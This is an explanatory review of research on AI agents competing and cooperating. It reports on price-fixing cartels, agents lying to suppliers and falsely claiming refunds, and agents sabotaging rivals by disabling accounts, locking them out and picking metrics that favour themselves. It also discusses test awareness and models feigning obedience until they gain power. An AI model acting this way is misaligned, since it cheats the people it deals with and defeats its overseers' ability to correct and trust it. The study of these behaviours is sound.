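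The distinction also affects what a regulator should do. If high prices persist only because nobody has tried a lower one, a single new competitor can break them. If the existing firms match every large cut, a newcomer gains much less, and the regulator may do better to make punishment harder, for example by limiting what rivals can see of each other. In the simulated financial market, prompted traders instructed to punish violations responded clearly when they could see each rival's orders. When they could see only the total, they often reacted to random changes and did not respond reliably to a real violation.

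Outcome measures can't make this distinction, including the market-division score that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to test their outside enforcer. The audit could also miss some collusion, because it forces a cut for only one period and agents may tolerate a single cut but punish repeated ones. It also requires a market that researchers can copy. For agents already working for real companies, researchers would have to build a replica or compare similar markets, which would give less certain results.

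### Agents that agreed on price floors

Anthropic reported an apparently clearer case of collusion in August 2026. It put three to eight prompted agents in a pricing game, gave them identical wholesale costs of 10 and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

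It is uncertain whether either group would pass Tran and Yu's audit, because Anthropic did not report forcing any agent to undercut the others. The agreement on minimum prices is good evidence that the agents were trying to collude, but they may not have been prepared to punish a member that broke it. In one of Tran and Yu's experiments, Qwen3-8B traders could send each other a message every period. Excluding messages sent when the asset was worth nothing, about four in five proposed acting together. None threatened a rival, and the traders did not respond when one of them deviated. Anthropic's agents were probably more capable than Qwen3-8B and may have behaved more like GPT-5.2. But in another Anthropic experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents defected at the same moment and lost much of their reward, so communication does not guarantee lasting cooperation.

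The identical prices are weaker evidence, because copies of one model that face the same costs might choose the same price without intending to support one another. Competition would also lead firms selling the same product to charge the same price, and Anthropic did not say how far the prices were above the competitive level.

Even a firm rule of matching every cut might not be enough to hold such a group together. Suppose n firms sell interchangeable products and share a total profit of Π per round. A firm that lowers its price by a penny could take nearly all of Π for one round. If the others then match the new price, everyone earns almost as much as before, so the cut pays. The threat would have to be harsher, such as dropping to cost permanently. The firm would then lose its share of all future profit, and undercutting doesn't pay if

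(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where δ is the value of a unit of profit next round compared with one now. Three firms need δ to be at least 0.67, while eight need 0.875. Larger groups are harder to hold together because each member gives up a smaller share by cheating. An audit of Anthropic's agents would therefore need to try small cuts as well as large ones and run for enough rounds to reveal a lasting price war.

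*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompted sellers can drift into high prices even when they cannot communicate. Warnings not to collude often failed when collusion remained profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it, much like the written ban in the market-division experiment.

### How often agents accept an offer to collude

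In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered prompted agents a chance to collude and counted how many accepted, whereas researchers studying pricing games have to infer collusion from what agents do. Before a four-player game, either a bluffing card game or a version of the river-cleaning game, they offered one agent a secret advantage to share with a partner of its choice. The advantage was either a private channel or strategic hints, and they told the agent that it was unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the alliance formed only if the partner also agreed.

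Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both advantages at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same advantages neutrally, still calling them private and exclusive but not unfair. They later tested four newer models with both descriptions. The table shows the percentage of offers that the newer models and the two that had refused accepted.

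| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The newer models refused openly unfair offers more often than most of the older ones, but all of them accepted the private channel every time the offer was worded neutrally. A model's refusal therefore shows little about what it would do if nobody pointed out the unfairness, and someone recruiting it into a scheme would have no reason to mention it.

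Accepting a neutral offer could be innocent, since secret alliances are a normal part of some games and the offer appeared to come from the game's designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz left the designer out but kept the warning about unfairness, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, so the designer's apparent approval did influence it. Most of the other models that had accepted the original offer still accepted nearly every time. The two models that had refused the original offer accepted similarly worded offers of harmless analysis and guidance tools in at most 37% of cases, less often than they accepted the secret advantages, so they were not simply agreeing to anything described neutrally.

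The agents' instructions also affected how often they accepted. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints dropped from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. Acceptance did not change among the eight open models in the comparison. Explicitly stating ethical concerns reduced acceptance more, to between 0% and 16% among the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

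These rates measure willingness to start colluding, not the ability to keep a cartel going. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test whether partners would punish one another for breaking an alliance. Many alliances failed to form because of the partners agents chose. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

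## Does competition teach AI systems to deceive and sabotage?

Training a language model to win over an audience usually makes it more deceptive, although most measured increases are small. Finished commercial models have also lied to suppliers, fixed prices and sabotaged one another in simulations. Those simulations didn't change the models' weights, so the causes must lie in earlier training, in the instructions or in what the models believed about their situation. Anthropic has linked some of the misconduct to one part of its training. The company later removed that part, which provided the closest thing to a test of that link in commercial models.

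### Learning what an audience prefers

El and Zou provide the most direct evidence because they measured the same models before and after training. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each message was based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and the training set had 1,024 of each. Each model wrote two competing drafts of a message, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred.

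With the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the winning draft and the reasoning that led to it. With the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. Text feedback minimises

−log π(m* | a) − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂),

where π is the probability the model gives to a text, a is the source material, m₁ and m₂ are the drafts, m* is the winner, tᵢ is reader i's comment and λ is 1. The simpler method uses only the first term. Neither term depends on whether a message is true. The readers saw only the drafts, so they could not compare them with the source.

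The researchers then had GPT-4o check messages about new products, candidates and events. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
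| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior also increased in both models. Llama's social media posts were the one exception to the trend, since they became more popular but contained less disinformation.

El and Zou summarise the sales result as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Training Llama to imitate winners raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while training it with text feedback raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the simulated readers seem to have been a reasonable guide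 to what sells.

Training increased false claims even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. Finding out whether the instructions limited the increase would require training the same models without them.

Rewarding successful lies may explain only part of the increase. Suppose a fraction f of a model's drafts contain a false claim, and a false draft beats an honest one with probability w. The fraction of winners with a false claim is then

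f² + 2f(1 − f)w,

which is about 2wf when f is small. If false drafts win 60% of the time, imitating the winners raises the rate of falsehood by about a fifth. Even if they always win, the rate can only double. Yet Qwen's disinformation on social media rose 2.4 times under the simpler method, from about 17 posts to 41 out of 1,024. In sales, the same method raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57% while its win rate hardly changed.

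The models may have learned to add specific details because readers preferred them, and more details mean more chances for error. In one example, the untrained model's post about a bombing gave no casualty figures. After text feedback, the model wrote that 80 people had died, while the article said at least 78. In another, it described a watch case as silicone when the source didn't mention silicone. Such errors misinform the reader whether or not the model learned to deceive, but a developer could reduce them by discarding inaccurate drafts before the readers vote. Training on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the increase in errors comes from competition and how much from fine-tuning itself.

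### Removing training that had encouraged dishonesty

The evidence on commercial models comes mainly from simulated vending machines. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a prompted agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its score is its final bank balance.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, they know that their rivals are AI systems but not which models. An agent can also report misconduct to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The Arena therefore has competition and a complaints procedure, but no working sanctions.

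Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all behaved badly in these simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists forming price cartels, falsely claiming to have paid refunds, and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 had received training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

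This evidence is useful because the developer knows what training each model received. But "contributed" allows for other causes, and Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. It is also unclear from Anthropic's description whether the models competed with each other during the training.

Some misconduct remained after Anthropic removed the training, although Anderson wrote that it disappeared. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds or tried to control rivals, but it still fixed prices, less often than earlier models. In one run, it accepted an invitation to collude, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that the agreement had held. It often threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, but only a test of its response to a price cut would show whether it meant to follow through. The system card reports no clear cases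 of the earlier misconduct, but it refers to Vending-Bench 2, where an agent has no competing machines to fix prices with. This probably explains much of the disagreement between these accounts.

Opus 4.8, which did not have this training, handled suppliers worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic links these weaknesses to the missing training, and said in May 2026 that it was working on a version that would teach business skills without the dishonesty.

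Some of the lost profit probably has another cause. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. The software therefore condensed the agent's history more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that this made the agent forget useful information. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. It also left its machine mostly empty at times, which has little to do with honesty.

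An agent can be hard to cheat without cheating others. For example, a buyer can refuse a suspicious membership fee without making up a quote from a rival seller. But Anthropic's experience suggests that one set of training tasks can make an agent both harder to cheat and more likely to cheat others, perhaps because the tasks rewarded good deals regardless of how the agent got them.

When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it tended to mention the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ethics and integrity. If these explanations reflect the real reasons, Opus 4.8 would probably behave worse after learning that management never acts.

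### What later models did

The improvement did not last. The table follows the models through September 2026, with balances from runs in which each model played alone.

| Model | Price-fixing | Other misconduct | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Deception, pressure on rivals | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less often | None found | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Lying to a supplier, planning to control a rival's supplies | Below Opus 4.7 |
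| Claude Opus 5 | In all six Arena games | Invented quotes, broken truces, almost no refunds | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Lying to suppliers, refusing refunds | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None reported | No lies | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lying to suppliers, keeping goods it hadn't paid for | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lying to suppliers and rivals, hiding duplicate shipments, refusing most refunds | $10,537 |

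Fable 5 came out in June 2026, less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

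In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs cautiously suggests that the model may avoid the conduct that is easiest to detect rather than the conduct that does the most harm. If so, training that penalizes detected misconduct could strengthen this tendency.

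In July, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game and was also the least reliable partner. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two by the competing GPT model and one by Kimi, a Chinese model. It refunded $8.54 over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. During one game, Opus 5 concluded that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund requests, with no clear penalty.

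Around the same time, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings can be true if the company's general tests put less pressure on a model than a contest for money does. Developers who train models in competition should therefore also test them in competition.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in September and never took part. But it continued to lie to suppliers. In one case, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

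Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This rule probably misses some lies, but the ones it counts are unlikely to be ordinary mistakes.

Both of these lies came from games with no rival AI system, which shows that an agent may deceive without a competitor when it can profit from doing so. Rivalry adds further opportunities, such as collusion, but any agent scored on money has an incentive to mislead a supplier.

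Deceit wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, while Fable 5, the only model to propose cartels in its Arena games, finished last. However, reinforcement learning can reinforce profitable lying even when a better honest strategy exists. An agent that gets a discount by lying about a quote receives more reward immediately, and it may never try the honest strategy that would have earned more over the year.

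The sequence from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 is weak evidence about any particular kind of training. Interpreting the relapse in Fable 5 and Opus 5 requires knowing whether they received a new version of the business training. The Arena's opponents also changed between comparisons. Opus 5.5 faced GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded. However, Opus 5.5's repeated rejections suggest that a lack of willing partners wasn't the main reason it formed no cartels.

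### Three agents and one codebase

Agents may also turn against each other when none is trying to make money. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment based on behavior it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Only one version could end up running, so the agents were competing for control of the shared system.

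Every model tested was quick to assume that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' with increasingly aggressive malware. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down competing programs and disguised code as another agent's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking out its rivals, while in other runs some agents gave up.

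Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and classified each conflict as ending by force, by all but one agent withdrawing, by a truce, or not at all. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

A truce did not necessarily mean that the agents had behaved well throughout. In some Mythos 5 runs, the conflict first ended by force, and the agents later reversed this and made peace. More capable models could lock out their rivals sooner, so the final outcome does not show some of the harm done along the way. In a real company, an hour of sabotage could damage a service even if the agents apologised afterwards.

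Successful truces usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. The agents then explained their goals, removed the malicious code and asked a human to decide. Anthropic attributes much of the older models' escalation to their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Better reasoning about others may therefore reduce sabotage, but it also helps an agent manipulate them.

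One group of Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs and let the winner keep control. The agent using the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own program, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents gave up their assignments without their users' agreement. The group avoided further sabotage, but the process was not entirely honest.

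The contest did not train the agents, so this experiment can't show that competition taught them to sabotage. The models had already learned to keep working until they finished a task, and that persistence may have been enough to cause the sabotage once another agent interfered with their work. Opus 4.8 also took part in the sabotage, although Anthropic had removed the business and robustness training that contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Removing it evidently did not prevent aggression in every kind of conflict.

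### Games that require lying

Social deduction games openly reward deception. A hidden impostor tries to avoid discovery while the other players discuss who it is and vote to remove a suspect. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play a game based on *Among Us*. They rewarded the innocent players for identifying the impostor from the discussion and for sending messages that moved others towards the right answer. This doubled the innocent players' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Competing against a liar can therefore improve lie detection when models are rewarded directly for finding the truth.

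In *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 already trained language models play a similar game. Models that had received reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This suggests that the two abilities may not improve together unless developers train both. But the reinforcement learning wasn't on the game itself, and the models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that it caused the imbalance. Lying is also part of the game, so a model can learn to play an impostor well without becoming more likely to deceive a customer.

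### Other explanations for the misconduct

Models in a vending simulation may misbehave because they think nobody real will be hurt. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 often noted that it was in a simulation.

The same awareness can also make a model behave better than it normally would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, cheating by Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice called the findings tentative, but they suggest that when a model behaves well in a test it can recognise, this could be partly because it recognises the test.

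Test awareness alone probably can't explain the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimates of how often awareness of being tested shaped a model's choices in its general behavior tests: 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The four-point rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is small compared with the drop from cartels in every Arena game to cartels in none, though test awareness may be more common in the Arena. cheema points out that Anthropic has said little about how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. Opus 4.8's behavior changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness.

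The simulation can also become a poor measure of business skill when a model suspects it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' account of Fable 5.2. The model remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of the test. It was partly right, because the designers had included dishonest suppliers and refund requests. The model placed small orders, bargained weakly and ranked twelfth.

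Anthropic's codebase experiment is harder to dismiss as role-play because the company modelled it on an incident from real use. El and Zou's results also don't depend on whether their models recognised a simulation. The models faced the same kind of task before and after training, so recognition could explain the rise in false claims only if it increased during training.

The goal in the instructions may be another cause. According to BusinessDay, Opus 4.6's instructions in the vending benchmark were to "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year". A model could reasonably read this as permission for underhanded tactics. But other models pursued profit in the same benchmark without lying, so the goal doesn't fully explain the misconduct. It probably brings out differences that earlier training produced. The agents in the codebase experiment sabotaged each other without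 being told to seek profit.

Developers could measure the effect of the goal by running the same model with and without a rule against false claims. In a similar comparison, from a study of AI managers cited by TechRepublic, an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. Such a rule would help a company that uses a finished model, but El and Zou's results suggest that it may stop working if the company then trains the model on sales.

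Models could also have picked up these tactics in pretraining, since human writing contains many accounts of bluffing over prices, such as by inventing a cheaper quote. El and Zou's models made some false claims before any competitive training, so the training increased an existing behavior. Models probably learn the tactics in pretraining, and later training affects how often they use them.

A developer could isolate the effect of competition by training copies of one model on the same business tasks, some with competitors and some without, and then testing them all in the same market. If training rewarded only profit, both groups would probably lie to suppliers more often than before. A larger increase in the group trained with competitors would be much better evidence that competition itself teaches deceit than an increase alone.

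## Does good conduct learned among AIs extend to people?

Agents that learn to cooperate with one another will not necessarily treat people well. They may have learned to respect only partners that can return favors or retaliate, or to obey rules only while they are penalized for breaking them. None of the experiments that trained agents to cooperate with rivals then tested how those agents treated people. The dispute therefore rests on arguments, small games and evidence from other kinds of training.

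*Generalisation* means applying learned behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Dealing with people would be such a situation for an agent raised among AIs, because people think slowly, can't be restored from a backup, and give orders instead of competing for food.

### Obedience and pretence

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo describes an agent that is nearly always rewarded for amassing resources during a long training phase, and then learns to run a company, where it must not hoard resources for itself. The agent could stop wanting resources, or it could keep wanting them and conclude that the best way to get them is to serve the company well until it has more power. Ngo thinks this pretence is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, whereas giving up the goal means undoing something that training repeatedly rewarded.

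Whether the agent is honest or only pretending to be, the company gets what looks like a good chief executive. Both kinds of agent take the same actions and earn the same reward, so further training on the same task can't select for the honest one.

The argument assumes that the agent wants something beyond the current task and can plan for it. A small network that has learned which moves lead to berries has no plan to hide. Ngo thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came closest to this pattern of long general training and brief fine-tuning, but wasn't sure it was useful to describe the model as having motivations. Newer models can at least reason about concealment. Claude Fable 5 considered passing off a price agreement as "market stabilization", which shows that it can pretend but not that it has a lasting goal.

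Ngo's remedy was to reward obedience to human instructions during the competitive phase itself. Hubinger (2020) objects in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that this could fail in the same way, since agents might follow instructions only because they believe doing so will help them get more resources.

A commenter on Ngo's essay had raised the same objection. Ngo hoped an early start would help because learning to follow instructions could begin 20% of the way through training, while learning to run a company is like starting a new task at 99%. Ngo thought 99% was probably an underestimate, because the 10,000 years of human civilisation are far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. Instructions can also conflict with whatever the agent already wants, which is much harder to arrange in a business task.

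Instructions that oppose an agent's interests work less well if the agent can calculate. Suppose an agent is ordered to leave 10 units of food alone, and the penalty for disobeying is equivalent to losing 50. An agent that values obedience will comply, but so will one that cares only about food and expects the penalty. If the chance of a penalty falls to p after training, the food-seeker complies only while 50p > 10, or p > 0.2. One commenter similarly argued that agents that obey because disobedient ones die would have nothing to fear outside the simulation.

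Starting early therefore helps most if the agent is still too simple to work out that obedience benefits it. But such an agent may also be too simple to form the idea of a person giving an order, and may learn to respond to a particular signal instead. For this reason, Ngo wants commands to come very clearly and directly from humans, and compares the problem to how evolution didn't make people want to spread their genes because that goal was too abstract for our ancestors to acquire.

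Ngo accepts that the plan relies heavily on agents who learn obedience in simulated tasks also being obedient in real ones. Later in the same series, Ngo adds that agents might learn to obey other artificial agents but not people. Some training with people could counter this, but Ngo expects it to be too expensive to be more than a small part of the total training.

### Hubinger's assessment

The first of the 11 proposals in Hubinger's comparison is a version of this approach. Developers would train agents in a world that rewards cooperation, honesty and acceptance of correction, then inspect the finished model before using it.

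Such a world rewards the right conduct only if that conduct performs best there, and Hubinger thought it would be very hard to predict which behaviour would do so in a world anywhere near as complex as the one in which humans evolved. Even if designers managed to isolate and rebuild whatever made early humans cooperative, the agents might cooperate with each other but not with us, much as people might not cooperate with aliens very different from themselves.

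Training could also produce an agent that behaves differently from the best performer. The inspection is meant to catch this with *transparency tools*, which let researchers examine what a network is computing, so they can discard a bad model and start again. Hubinger thought inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had simply learned the wrong goal, but probably not one that was trying to fool the inspectors. The checks would likely have to be part of training to prevent deception from developing at all.

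Reading a model's written reasoning, a common way to inspect it, has since become less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more work into methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

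Hubinger also doubted that the approach could keep up with other ways of building AI. Running reinforcement learning in a rich simulated world could cost far more than training on text, especially if the features that make the world safe also make it harder to simulate. Designers would also have to reward every skill they wanted the agent to have, from good decision-making to answering questions. Hubinger added that the cost comparison would not matter if training on text alone turned out not to be enough to build powerful systems.

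Five years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Developers had trained the current models on human writing before training them to pursue tasks, so their conduct is weak evidence about agents that begin in competition.

### When the other side can't retaliate

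A different objection applies even to agents that hide nothing. If an agent cooperates because its partners can repay it or retaliate, it has no reason to treat others well when they can do neither. People might be unable to repay or retaliate against AI systems much more capable than they are.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes the point precisely. As before, cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting earns the defector 1. An agent plays against a person who uses tit-for-tat but manages to retaliate only with probability r. If a point in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now, a defection gains the agent 1 point and costs it 3rδ on average, so cooperation pays while

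3rδ > 1.

If δ is 0.9, r must be above about 0.37.

| Chance that the person can retaliate (r) | Agent's average gain from a defection |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 |
| 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | +0.46 |
| 0 | +1.00 |

What an agent does lower down the table depends on what it learned higher up. Suppose all its training partners could retaliate every time. It may have picked up a plain habit of cooperating, which would continue at r = 0 until further learning showed that defection pays. It may instead have learned to estimate r and act accordingly, in which case it will turn on the person as soon as r drops below 0.37. Or it may value each of the person's points at some fraction w of its own. A defection then costs it a further 3w, and it cooperates when

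3w + 3rδ > 1.

When r = 0, this requires w > 1/3. All three agents would have cooperated throughout training and earned the same reward, so a designer couldn't use the training results to choose between them. For people to be safe at r = 0, the agent has to learn to care about others whether or not they repay it.

Some evidence from trained agents fits this argument. The language models that Piche and colleagues fine-tuned to reciprocate took some advantage of partners that never retaliated, though those partners still earned more than greedy agents did from each other. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, reciprocity between sellers harmed buyers, who had no part in it. Borah's kings often took nearly everything from agents that could not stop them, but instructions alone put those models in charge, so their conduct isn't evidence of what agents learn from competition.

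An obvious change to the training is to add partners that can't repay good treatment, but the designer then has to provide the incentive to treat them well. *Half-baked alignment idea* proposes doing this by penalising all agents whenever a "non-copyable" one is harmed. This brings back Ngo's problem, because an agent may learn to avoid the penalty without caring about the victim.

The same proposal includes a more indirect method, in which an agent is the most intelligent in its world until a more intelligent one arrives and treats it according to how it treated the weak. The proposal also discusses a form of reincarnation, in which agents don't know how intelligent they will be in their next life. Both methods rely on punishment by a judge instead of retaliation by the victim. If mistreating a weak agent gains 1 point, and a judge who would take away 10 arrives with probability m, treating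 it decently is the better choice when 10m > 1, ignoring any delay. An agent that becomes confident that nobody more powerful is coming would estimate m as close to zero and lose this reason to behave well.

Participants in the discussion also worried that good treatment would not transfer to humans just because humans are different. One suggestion was to give agents visible traits unrelated to their behavior, so that they learn to judge others by their choices. This might stop an agent from discriminating against people for being biological. It would do less to stop discrimination against people for being weak, because weakness isn't a superficial trait when it leaves someone unable to retaliate.

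People may also keep some power to retaliate. They own the computers, can shut agents down, and can take a company to court over what its agents do. As long as r stays high enough, reciprocity gives agents a reason to behave well, whatever their motives. A society that relies on reciprocity has to keep r high, which becomes harder as agents learn to avoid detection and as switching them off becomes more expensive.

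### Testing a method instead of an agent

Cannell's simulated worlds avoid part of this problem. Under his main plan, researchers would take a design that had done well in simulation and use it to train new agents in the real world, which doesn't require moving the original agent or its memories out of the simulation. Cannell explained this to a reader who had asked what would happen once an AI left its simulation and discovered that its mind was part of the physical world.

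An agent's habits towards its simulated neighbours therefore don't need to carry over to people. But the design must still tend to produce altruists, even though the new agents will grow up in a very different place. The same reader pointed out that some behaviour appears only in larger systems, and that a large system might be able to change parts of itself that the designers had assumed were fixed.

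Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a design is good if most designs are bad. Suppose one design in ten reliably produces altruists and always passes, while each of the others has a one-in-five chance of passing. Only 36% of the designs that pass will be good (0.10 out of 0.10 + 0.18). Requiring a pass in two separate worlds raises this to 74% if errors in the two worlds are independent. But the errors may be correlated. Cannell's worlds all leave out computers, so a design whose agents become dangerous only when they can copy themselves might pass in every one.

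Another critic worried that testing an agent in a simulated village could expose a psychopath but not show how the agent treats outsiders. The critic also worried that a world with few resources might make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell agreed that the tests need enough other agents, and perhaps enough different kinds, but saw no reason that testing an agent's altruism would require a more realistic world than developing its intelligence. The worry about outsiders matters most for people, who would be outsiders to any society of AIs.

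### Conditions for values that people would recognise

In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account of competition. Millidge starts from the worry that competition among huge numbers of AIs would eliminate every value except the pursuit of resources, and answers that human values themselves came from fierce competition. Groups that cooperate defeat individuals that don't, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at people who break the rules. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. Many competing AIs might develop something similar, but only under certain conditions.

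| Condition | Why it favours cooperative values | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can restrain a member that cheats | One agent might become stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation is worth something | Agents with a single goal each have less to offer one another |
| Cheating is possible | Many values exist to prevent it | Agents that can read each other's minds may not need such values |
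| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | Better memories could make cooperation stronger |
| Good communication | Large groups can reach agreements | Agents could share internal states, or even merge |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | Agents might calculate exactly when stealing pays |

Millidge notes that an agent stronger than any single rival still needs to cooperate, because the others can join forces. In this account, moral values also depend on limited computation, because a moral rule is a shortcut for people who can't work out the consequences of every theft. AIs that could work them out would still cooperate most of the time, perhaps always, but they would have no values in the moral philosopher's sense.

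A commenter objected that it doesn't take extraordinary intelligence to drop such a shortcut. People abandon useful habits as soon as something works better, as when they switch to a new kind of appointment calendar. But caring about a friend for the friend's own sake continues after the friend stops being useful. In the repeated game, this is the difference between a habit of cooperating and a w above 1/3. Another commenter thought the relevant precedent was humans' treatment of other species, which is not encouraging.

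A reply that appears to be by Millidge concedes much of this. It says that competition is likely to produce cooperation, but that the cooperation need not include humans or lead to values that people would consider good.

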